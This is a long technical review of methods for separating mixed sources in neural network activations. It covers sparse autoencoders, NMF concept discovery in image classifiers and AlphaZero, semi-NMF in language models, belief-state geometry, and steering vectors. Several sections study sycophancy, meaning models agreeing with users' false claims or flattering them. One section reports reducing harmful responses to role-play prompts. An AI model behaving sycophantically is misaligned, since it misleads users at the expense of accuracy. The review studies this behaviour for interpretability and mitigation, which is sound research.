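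The claim about the best encoder also fails when the SAE has spare units. In two dimensions, four units along the positive and negative axes reconstruct every activation exactly, whatever the sources are. Without a sparsity penalty, an SAE can therefore fit perfectly without containing any true source. The recovery theorem assumes that no two sources have a positive inner product, a condition that at most 2M directions in M dimensions can meet. The researchers' test used 200 sources in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. Each SAE unit responded to fewer sources as the sources became rarer, which supports the importance of sparsity. However, the theory describes the limits of one simplified design and does not show that separation is impossible in general.

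### Tests with known sources

Some SAEs fail to recover the sources even when the data determine them. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 examples, each combining 5 of 100 random directions in 80 dimensions. A random dictionary of this size almost certainly has a spark of 81, far above the required 10. Yet the directions learned by an ordinary top-k SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true directions.

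Their ordered version reached 0.81. It repeatedly rebuilds the activations from only the first few directions in its dictionary, so the most common sources have to come first. Changing the training objective and schedule recovered much of what the ordinary SAE had missed. But in a second set of synthetic tests, the ordered version was only about as consistent between runs as ordinary SAEs.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran a larger test of when SAEs recover sources and when they merge them. The data had 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. Each source was active in one example out of 32, so each example had about eight active sources, with weights between 1 and 2. In some settings, a fraction of the sources formed pairs in which one was never active without the other, as in absorption. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with ReLU encoders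 across ten settings, which varied this fraction, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size. An SAE counted as successful if every true source had its own learned direction with a cosine of at least 0.95.

None of the 200 SAEs succeeded, and none merged a pair. Even in the best setting, only 3.6% of the true sources had a distinct close match, averaged across runs. The SAEs still rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but they used 10 to 28 times the true density of active sources. They also failed when no sources were paired, so absorption cannot explain the failure.

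Plascencia then doubled the training time in one setting, with almost no effect. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure covered all 165 planned combinations of settings and again produced no recoveries or mergers. A third of these runs could not have succeeded because their dictionaries had only 128 directions for 256 sources, but the rest had enough.

Plascencia describes the result as "not an impossibility claim". A random dictionary in 64 dimensions almost certainly has a spark of 65, so the weights are unique for up to 32 active sources, four times the typical number. But the result does not show that training alone caused the failure, because the one-step encoder may be unable to represent the right weights. Even if the encoder read along the true directions, interference would give inactive sources readings with a typical size of about 0.54. With a threshold of 1,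 the smallest true weight, it would report about eight false sources per example, as many as are active. Plascencia leaves the cause open and proposes testing exact sparse coding and other kinds of SAE on the same data, which could show how much of the failure comes from the encoder and how much from training.

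## What these factorisations find inside neural networks

Unlike synthetic data, real networks do not come with known sources to compare against. Researchers therefore judge a factorisation by whether people can recognise its sources and whether changing a source changes the network's output as expected. The earliest tests used image classifiers.

### Parts of images

A convolutional network processes an image as a grid of positions, and a deep layer computes a few hundred numbers at each position. Many of these networks apply ReLU, so none of the numbers is negative and NMF can factorise them without adjustment.

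*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) made each grid position in each image a column of X. Each row of H then holds the weights of one source at every position. These weights form a heat map of where the source is strong when they are arranged back into the grid and enlarged to the size of the image.

In photographs of a gymnast, one source covered most of her body. Two sources (K = 2) separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and with four, one covered the beam. The method also found matching parts in photographs of pyramids and of the Taj Mahal, although neither was a category in the network's training. One of these sets had only five images.

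To check the parts, Collins and colleagues compared the heat maps with outlines drawn by people. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by a source and a part by the total area the two cover. For elephants with K = 3, the overlap was 46% for back and head, 25% for torso and 21% for legs. The heat maps are coarse, which lowers the scores even when a source is in the right place. The outlines also can't be used to determine the right value of K. In photographs of motorbikes, two sources matched "wheel", and their heat maps showed one following the top and the other the bottom. The outlines didn't divide the wheel, so the comparison can't show whether the network treats the two halves differently.

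### Testing the concepts on people

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested whether such sources help people predict what a network will do. They took all the images that a network assigned to one class, including its mistakes, and cut random crops from them. They treated each crop as one example and averaged its activations over all positions. NMF then gave a set of sources, or "concepts", for that class. For "chain saw", these seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

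People were shown the image crops with the largest weights for each concept, and heat maps of where the concept appeared in a new image. The method also ranked the concepts by importance. It multiplied the concepts' weights by random numbers between zero and one, rebuilt the activations, and measured how much of the variation in the network's output was due to each concept. In one example, the network labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most important concepts for that label were dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

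When a concept was hard to understand, the researchers took the 10% of crops with the largest weights for it and factorised their activations at an earlier layer. They reasoned that later layers merge concepts from the same class, so an earlier layer might still keep them apart.

In the main user study, participants saw images with the network's predictions and an explanation, and then had to predict its output on new images. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations:

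| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best method showing only important regions | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE, an earlier concept method | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

CRAFT helped a lot with huskies and wolves, where the network had a bias for participants to discover. By the last session, participants' accuracy was 95.5% with CRAFT and 62.9% without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than the next best method. For foxes, no method helped, and participants with CRAFT did worse than those with no explanation.

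A separate study tested the sub-concepts by asking participants to find the one crop among five that came from a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy rose from 61% for concepts to 67% for sub-concepts among 37 laypeople, and from 70% to 75% among 36 machine-learning experts. The experts' improvement was not statistically significant.

These results show that the concepts were coherent and sometimes useful. But several factorisations may fit the same activations, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge, and the participants saw only one. A blend of two true sources could also look coherent if the two usually appear together.

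### Chess without human examples

Networks trained on human labels have a reason to develop concepts that people recognise, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing itself, without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) factorised AlphaZero's activations on 10,000 positions. Each square of each board was an example with 256 measurements. They used K = 36 for each of the network's 20 blocks. The weights of each source formed a pattern on the chessboard.

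Some sources had a clear meaning. One in the first block showed where the player's pieces could move along a diagonal, but only up to three squares away. This fits the network's design, in which each step combines information from neighbouring squares, so longer moves take several blocks to compute. A source in the third block seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could reach each square. Another gave larger weights to squares that were good targets for a move, such as a square with an undefended queen.

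Most sources in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong K, that activations may no longer correspond to particular squares, or that the sources may be too complex to understand without the earlier blocks. Even for the sources they could interpret, they consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

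### When a good reconstruction changes the prediction

NMF treats an error of a given size as equally bad in every direction, but a network may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose moving an activation by one unit in one direction changes the log-odds of "rabbit" by 40, while moving it in another direction changes nothing. An error of 0.1 is harmless in the second direction, but in the first it can lower the log-odds from 2 to −2, which reduces the probability of "rabbit" from 88% to 12%.

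Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore added a term to the NMF objective:

½‖X − WH‖² + λ·KL(p(X) ‖ p(WH)).

p(X) stands for the network's predicted probabilities from the original activations, and p(WH) for those from the reconstruction. The new term depends on the rest of the network, so the usual multiplicative updates no longer work. FACE instead takes gradient steps and sets any negative entries to zero.

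The researchers compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, an earlier NMF method, using 25 sources per class. The table gives the results for ResNet-34, one of the two networks they tested, on three image collections. The deletion score measures how quickly accuracy falls as the most important sources are removed, and higher is better.

| Images | Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
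|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
| | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

ICE had the smallest squared error on every collection, but its reconstructions changed the predictions more than those of FACE. A method can also preserve the network's top prediction for some classes but not others. The network classified all the original "train" images correctly, but it recognised only 40% of them from the activations CRAFT reconstructed, compared with all of them for FACE.

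FACE's lower KL divergence is partly expected, because the method minimises it directly. The deletion scores are better evidence that its sources affect the network's predictions. The agreement measured by KL divergence is also still far from perfect. An inequality that Bhusal and colleagues cite limits the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities to √(2·KL). For the ImageNet figure of 0.220, this limit is 0.66, so up to about a third of the probability could still move from some classes to others.

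Bhusal and colleagues argue that agreement with the network's predictions helps to tell useful sources from spurious ones. This agreement can help to choose a better approximation WH, but both terms of FACE's objective depend only on the product WH. If blended, non-negative sources give the same product as the true ones, the objective has the same value for both and cannot be used to choose between them.

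The choice of method can change which part of an image the top concept highlights. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept highlighted hair, ICE's highlighted the forehead, and FACE's highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on faces. They did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether people understand FACE's concepts as well as CRAFT's.

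### Groups of neurons in language models

Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which computes a value for each of its many neurons, then adds each neuron's direction to the residual stream, scaled by that value. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) factorised these values in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, using semi-NMF because the values can be negative.

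A source here is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. After each step of the fit, the method kept the largest 1% of the entries in each source and set the rest to zero. Semi-NMF alone places no outer limit on the sources, and this rule narrows the range of possible sources. Whether the rule leads to the true sources depends on whether those sources use few neurons.

The study covered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with K between 100 and 400. For each source, a larger language model read the texts with the largest weights and wrote a description, such as "historical documentation". It then wrote five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the sources responded more strongly to the matching sentences. This result was about as good as that of public SAEs and better than that of SAEs trained on the same data with the same number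 of directions.

In the causal test, the researchers started each text with "I think that" and added a source's direction while the model continued it. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations each. A language model scored every continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the researchers kept the result from each source's best setting. On a sample of 50 continuations, these scores agreed well with human scores (rank correlation 0.8).

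Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE at every layer tested. It also often matched or beat a supervised method, which subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the target concept. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the direction this method finds picks up unrelated concepts that happen to appear in the sentences about the target concept.

However, all the methods had modest scores. For Llama, semi-NMF's average combined score for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2. The comparison with public SAEs may also favour semi-NMF, because it used 100 random directions from the SAEs' much larger dictionaries. These contain many narrow features, while a factorisation with only 100 sources has to concentrate on common patterns.

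Three ways of starting the fit gave similar average scores, so the quality of the result does not depend much on the starting point. The runs may still have found different sources, since different factorisations can score equally well.

### Shared neurons

Related sources often shared neurons. Shafran and colleagues compared the sources for the seven days of the week in GPT-2 Large. All seven shared one set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Strengthening the shared set raised the logits for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0.

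Strengthening the neurons exclusive to one day usually raised the logit for that day and lowered the logits for the other days. Monday's neurons raised "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other days by between 0.1 and 1.2. The separation was not always clean. Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6, and Tuesday's raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 while lowering every other day by at least 2.2.

When the researchers applied semi-NMF again to the sources, with a smaller K, sources for single days merged into broader ones such as "weekend". So a split between sources may reflect a real hierarchy in the network, with a common part and several specific parts.

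This matters when removing a tendency. If flattery and politeness were built in the same way, deleting all the neurons in the flattery source would also weaken politeness, but deleting only the neurons exclusive to flattery might leave much of the flattery in place.

The published examples are mostly words and topics, like those in ICA Lens, and do not yet include such tendencies. Shafran and colleagues also leave open whether the method works with thousands of sources.

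### Removing knowledge with semi-NMF

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) later tried to erase 18 subjects, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from two language models. One of their methods uses the same factorisation, semi-NMF, to find the sources connected with a subject, then removes those directions from the MLP weights. They compared it with CRISP, which uses SAE features, and RMU, which trains the model to replace its activations on the subject with random ones.

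The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly. Each question had four options, so a model that had lost all knowledge of the subject would score about 25%.

| | Erased subject | Similar subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 43.8 | 75.1 | 58.7 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
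| RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 62.2 |

Semi-NMF erased the least and did the most damage elsewhere. The loss on similar subjects suggests that the deleted directions were not specific to the target. Those deleted for Harry Potter, for instance, might also have carried knowledge of other fantasy novels.

The results improved when Suslik and colleagues also edited the token embeddings (the model's initial vectors) of the words most closely connected with the subject. They used a different factorisation for these embeddings, which favours sparse weights but allows negative ones. Accuracy on the erased subject fell to 29.1% with semi-NMF, and accuracy on similar subjects rose slightly, to 76.4%.

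The combination was also the hardest to reverse. After further training on a few paragraphs about the erased subject, the model's accuracy rose to only 35%. Accuracy rose to 47% for RMU and 52% for CRISP with the same embedding edits, and to 70% and 76% without the edits. Semi-NMF may therefore have removed knowledge that the other methods only suppressed, although the study does not establish what caused the difference. The study also did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

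### Beliefs as points in a simplex

All these studies started with a factorisation, then tried to interpret its sources. Another line of research starts from a prediction of what the activations should look like. It uses hidden Markov models, which produce a sequence of symbols from a hidden state that changes at random over time.

Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. In each state, it prints that state's letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. Before printing the next letter, it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. A reader sees only the letters. To predict the next one as well as possible, the reader has to keep track of how likely each state is.

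With no information, these probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After the letter A, they become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Allowing for a possible change of state gives (0.73, 0.135, 0.135). If the next letter is B, Bayes' rule then gives about (0.375, 0.555, 0.069). Each of these vectors is called a belief. Its entries are non-negative and sum to one, so every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

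In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of this kind. They calculated the correct belief after each sequence and looked for a linear map from the activations to these beliefs. The map reproduced the predicted arrangement of points, even when that arrangement was an intricate fractal. They could recover the beliefs from the last layer for one process, but had to combine several layers for another.

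If activations depend linearly on beliefs, they follow X = WH with weights that sum to one. Each source is the activation for certainty about one hidden state, and the mixing weights are the beliefs. In the example, even an endless run of the letter A raises the belief in state A to only about 98%, so no example is quite pure, but a minimum-volume method would still place its corners very close to the true ones.

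Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states, so they could fit the map directly and did not have to solve that blind problem. Nobody has a list of the hidden states for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for similar simplexes in a full language model and reported both positive and null results.

A triangular shape is weak evidence in such a search, because any three non-negative weights lie in a triangle once divided by their total. The predictions at points inside the triangle are more informative. In the example, the next letter is A with a probability of 73% if the state is certainly A, and 13.5% if it is certainly B or C. At the belief (0.375, 0.555, 0.069), the probability should be the weighted average of these, about 36%. If a candidate triangle represents beliefs, moving an activation within it should change the model's predictions in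 this gradual way, but there is no reason to expect this if the triangle only groups three related words.

### Sums of several mixtures

A single simplex may also be too simple a shape. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each activation in DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, is a sum of several weighted averages, each over its own group of concepts. For example, the activation for a patch of an image might be the sum of a weighted average of animals, one of colours and one of textures. The proposal is called the Minkowski representation hypothesis, because the set of all sums of one point from each of several shapes is their Minkowski sum.

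The design of transformers gives a reason to expect this. An attention head, the part of a layer that gathers information from other positions, outputs a weighted average of vectors from those positions, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The layer applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results, which gives a sum of weighted averages.

The DINOv2 study also uses archetypal analysis, which describes activations as weighted averages of a few extreme ones, as evidence. But a good fit with archetypes does not show that there are several groups. Suppose one group contains rabbit, fox and horse, and the other contains brown and white. The animals form a triangle and the colours form a segment. Their sum is a prism with six corners, so archetypal analysis with K = 6 can fit every activation perfectly. Its sources would then be combinations such as "brown rabbit" and "white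 fox", not the five separate concepts.

In this case, an analyst could still find the two groups, because the step from brown rabbit to white rabbit is the same as the step from brown fox to white fox. In general, however, the shape does not determine the groups, as the DINOv2 study proves. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of an equilateral triangle and the same triangle upside down, but it is also the sum of three line segments. Activations that fill a hexagon could therefore come from two groups of three concepts or from three groups of two. More examples would not help, because both explanations allow exactly the same activations.

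The analyst could look for the missing information in the network's intermediate steps by recording each attention head's output before the layer adds it to the others. This would separate groups that belong to different heads, but groups that the network combines within one head, or already combined in an earlier layer, would remain mixed.

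## Separating behaviours when the contrast pairs are themselves mixed

Factorising ordinary activations produces many sources, and the analyst must then work out which of them, if any, concerns a given behaviour. Researchers who already have a behaviour in mind usually start from contrast pairs instead. A common target is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Each pair consists of two inputs or responses meant to differ only in the target behaviour, and researchers use the pairs to compute a steering vector to add to the model's activations. But the two sides of a pair usually differ in other ways too, and these differences end up in the vector.

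### What a difference of means contains

The usual steering vector is a difference of means:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it).

If activations follow X = WH + E, and h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the average mixing weights in the two sets, then

v = W(h̄₊ − h̄₋) + noise = Δ₁w₁ + Δ₂w₂ + … + Δ_K w_K + noise,

where Δ_k is the difference between the two sets in the average weight of source k. If source 1 is sycophancy, only Δ₁w₁ is wanted. The other terms appear because the sets also differ in, say, length, warmth or topic. More pairs reduce the noise but leave these terms unchanged.

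Small differences in many other sources can add up to a large error in v. Suppose the sets differ by 0.6 in sycophancy and by 0.3 in each of ten other sources, and that the directions are all perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine between v and the sycophancy direction is then only 0.6/√(0.36 + 10 × 0.09) = 0.53.

The two sets don't have to be pure, because anything they share cancels out. However, an impure baseline makes the other differences matter more. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) told a model to respond neutrally, but its responses still leaned towards sycophancy. If such a baseline halves the difference in sycophancy to 0.3, the cosine in the example falls to 0.30.

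### Labels and topics in the vector

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, examined a vector that seemed to repair a failure of logic. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to decide whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). It never recognised a contradiction, even between "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". The researchers computed the vector by subtracting the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes. But on contradiction questions, every success has the label "contradiction" and every failure has the label "entailment", so the vector contains the difference between the labels as well as any difference in reasoning.

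When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only on contradiction questions, accuracy rose to 100%. When they added it on entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times, so the vector mostly pushed it towards that label. A vector from principal component analysis caused a similar drop, to 44.2%. This evidence comes from one small model. The other model tested, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, got only 45.2% of the entailment questions right without the vector, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

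Contrast pairs for sycophancy would have the same problem if the sycophantic answer were always "yes".

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated steering vectors with topic information. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while in another of the same size, about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. Each concept's vector was its mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one. The skewed vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction.

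### Choosing a better contrast

Better pairs can remove some of the unwanted terms without a new algorithm. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, define sycophancy as a change of answer caused by a user's stated belief. Each of their multiple-choice questions has four forms, with or without the belief and with a supplied answer that agrees with it or opposes it. As a simple model, suppose that stating the belief adds b to the activation, supplying the agreeing answer adds a, and the combination adds a further s:

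| | Belief stated | Belief removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answer | a + b + s | a |
| Opposing answer | b | 0 |

The usual method compares the two answers while the belief is present. This completion contrast gives a + s, a mix of the answer itself and sycophancy. Hassani and colleagues keep the answer fixed and compare the prompts with and without the belief. For the agreeing answer, this condition contrast gives b + s. They also list the agreeing answer first as often as second, so the effect of its position cancels out.

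The condition contrast removes a but introduces b, which includes any sign that the user has expressed an opinion, whether or not the model's answer follows it. Subtracting the completion contrast without the belief from the completion contrast with the belief would leave only s. However, this would also discard any pull towards the user's view that doesn't depend on which answer the prompt supplies.

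Hassani and colleagues report that their best interventions removed up to 90% of the effect of stated beliefs in three models. But all the subtraction methods they compare use the new condition contrast, so the comparison doesn't show how much that contrast helped.

Bohacek and colleagues replace pairs with a graded series. They had a model rewrite each neutral response three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so, which gives seven levels. From an SAE with 65,536 directions, they kept those whose average activation never fell over the three steps from neutral to one of the extremes. This test excludes nuisances that appear only at some levels, but not those that grow with every rewrite. As a check, they measured several features of style, such as politeness and hedging, and found that these changed only modestly, while length did not steadily rise or fall. A direction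 unrelated to sycophancy also has a 1 in 24 chance that its four averages, from neutral to a given extreme, will be in rising order.

### Projecting out shared variation

If the analyst knows a contaminant's direction u, scaled to length one, subtracting (u·v)u from the contrast vector v removes it. Removing a topic direction this way requires topic labels. Xenos and colleagues did this for their skewed data, and the score recovered from 0.306 to 0.583.

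Their own method needs no topic labels, but it does need labelled examples of several other concepts. For each concept c, it measures how the activations spread around μ, the average of the concept means:

S_c = average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ.

For the target concept t, it then computes

A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts),

where r sets how strongly to penalise variation in the other concepts. The method keeps the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues and projects the steering vector onto the space they span. Suppose the mean squared value along the sycophancy direction is 4 for sycophantic examples and 1 for the others, while along a topic direction it is 3 and 5. If A has no cross terms and r = 1, the eigenvalues are 3 and −2, so the method with k = 1 keeps sycophancy and discards the topic.

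On the skewed data, the projected vector scored 0.543, or 88% of its score with the natural mix of topics. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction was only 0.071. The method depends on the other concepts' examples varying in topic too. If only the sycophantic examples were about poetry, the projection would probably keep the poetry direction. The projection could also discard part of the sycophancy direction if the other concepts included a similar one, such as politeness.

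### Unmixing the differences

When the contaminants are unknown, the analyst can keep each pair's difference as a separate column and unmix the columns. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs that differ in several unknown concepts. If activations depend linearly on concepts, the difference between two activations is Wδ, where W maps concept weights to activations and δ holds the changes in those weights. Unchanged concepts cancel, so the concepts that remain may be fewer than the activation dimensions, even if the network represents far more concepts in total.

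A sparse shift autoencoder estimates δ with a linear encoder, rebuilds the difference with a linear decoder, and limits the average number of non-zero entries in δ. The entries may be negative because a concept can become weaker. A linear encoder can recover δ exactly here, whereas an ordinary SAE's one-step encoder cannot always recover sparse weights when there are more sources than dimensions.

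Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the changing sources, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

1. Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
2. No changing source is a combination of the others, so there are at most as many as there are dimensions.
3. The changes are varied enough to span every dimension of δ.
4. For every source, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in each of the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

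The analyst must also set the sparsity limit to the true average number of changes and give δ one entry for each changing source.

For example, suppose every pair differs in exactly two of flattery, caution and doubt, with each combination equally common. No pair isolates a single tendency, but the fourth condition can still hold. The true answer uses two non-zero entries per pair. A rival answer could replace the flattery direction with flattery minus doubt, and add the change in flattery to the weight on the doubt direction. It would then use three entries for pairs that differ in flattery and caution and two for the rest, an average of 2.33, so the sparsity limit excludes it. The sizes of the changes have to vary, because if every rise in flattery came with an equal fall in doubt when those two changed together, the rival's average would also be 2.

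Differences may also help with absorption, where an SAE merges praise with flattery because praise always occurs with flattery. If two answers are equally flattering and only one contains praise, they differ only in praise.

To test the method, Joshi and colleagues measured how well the learned entries correlated with concept labels. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B on five of the eight datasets. The linear probe is a classifier trained on the labels.

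| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage is large only for the constructed word pairs with correlated concepts. For sycophancy, the method did somewhat better than ordinary SAEs but far worse than the labelled probe. The theorem does not cover these tests, because δ had as many entries as the activations have dimensions. When Joshi and colleagues gave δ more entries than there were changing concepts, agreement with the concepts fell substantially, although steering became more accurate. They do not claim their method always beats SAEs.

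Unmixing also cannot separate behaviours that are perfectly confounded in the pairs. If the sycophantic answer is always "yes", sycophancy and saying "yes" always change together, which violates the fourth condition. The learned entry could blend the two and still correlate perfectly with the sycophancy label.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to find out what a steering vector contains. For each activation in the set with the behaviour, they subtract the most similar activation from the other set. They then train an SAE with only 16 directions on the differences. The weights are non-negative and the decoder has no constant term, so every rebuilt difference is a sum of these directions.

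In one experiment, they compared medical text with general instructions in Qwen2.5-7B. At the later of two layers, four directions passed their filter, corresponding to cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. They steered the model on 128 instructions with each direction and with the difference of means, and had another language model name the concept that steering added each time. The average similarity between these names was 0.205 for the difference of means and 0.329 for the four directions. The separate directions produced more consistent names in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the exception, the difference of means was already narrow, since it mainly represented cyberattacks.

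Language models filtered the 16 directions and kept between two and seven. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences and found that it explained part of this improvement. The measure also favours narrow directions, so a fragment of a true source could score higher than the whole source. They present the results as evidence that a steering vector can contain several concepts, but do not claim to have identified the true sources.

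### Is sycophancy one source?

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether sycophancy has a single mechanism. They defined three behaviours in advance:

- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats a user's false claim, although it knows the right answer when asked neutrally.
- Genuine agreement: the model repeats a user's true claim.
- Sycophantic praise: the model praises the user excessively, whether or not the claim is true.

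They used nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of facts such as translations and which country a city is in. In these, they independently varied whether the claim was true and whether praise was present. For each behaviour, they took the mean activation on examples with that behaviour and subtracted the mean on all other examples. They then took the main direction shared by the nine datasets.

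In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average effect across layers, in percentage points:

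| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
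| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The figures for the two kinds of agreement are weaker evidence than they seem. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so genuine agreement had little room to rise and sycophantic agreement had little room to fall. Adding a single "agree with the user" direction in one case and subtracting it in the other could produce the same pattern.

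A test on TruthfulQA questions largely avoids this problem, because Qwen3-30B already agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. Steering's effect on its target was at least 4.5 times its largest side effect for sycophantic agreement, and at least 2.9 times for genuine agreement.

The angles also count against a single agreement direction, but they don't show that the labelled behaviours are the sources. Suppose there are only two sources, with perpendicular directions a for agreeing with the user and t for giving a true answer. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to a + t, and the one for sycophantic agreement to a − t. The cosine between them is

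(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²)/(‖a‖² + ‖t‖²).

In early layers, where the network may not yet represent whether the answer is true, t is short and the cosine is close to 1. When t is 93% as long as a, the cosine is 0.07. Steering would also look selective, because when a − t is added, both parts make the model more likely to repeat a false claim, but they work against each other on a true one.

The study therefore shows that one agreement signal is not enough and that researchers can steer the named behaviours fairly independently. It cannot show which sources a blind method would find, because a difference of means gives one direction per label, however the labels divide the behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

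The result for praise also depends on the design, because the researchers added praise to responses independently of whether the claim was true. In ordinary conversations, a single habit of pleasing people could produce both praise and agreement. The researchers acknowledge that they had no natural benchmark for praise, and that sycophancy probably includes other behaviours, such as emotional validation.

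### Prompted roles and principal components

Asking a model to play a role is another way to approximate a pure example. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. They used a language model to discard responses that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations over the rest.

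All roles answered the same questions, so comparing roles largely cancels out the questions' content. This works best where the contributions of persona and task add together, as they approximately did at some layers in Xu's tests. But a single role may still mix several sources. A ghost, for instance, may combine sadness, old-fashioned language and the claim to have no body.

Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the averages. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical roles, such as bard and ghost, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The model's default behaviour, which they call the Assistant, was only 3% of the range away from one end. On the other leading components, it was at least 27% of the range away from either end.

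They then defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation for default behaviour minus the mean for fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis's cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. Preventing activations from falling below a set value along this axis reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests.

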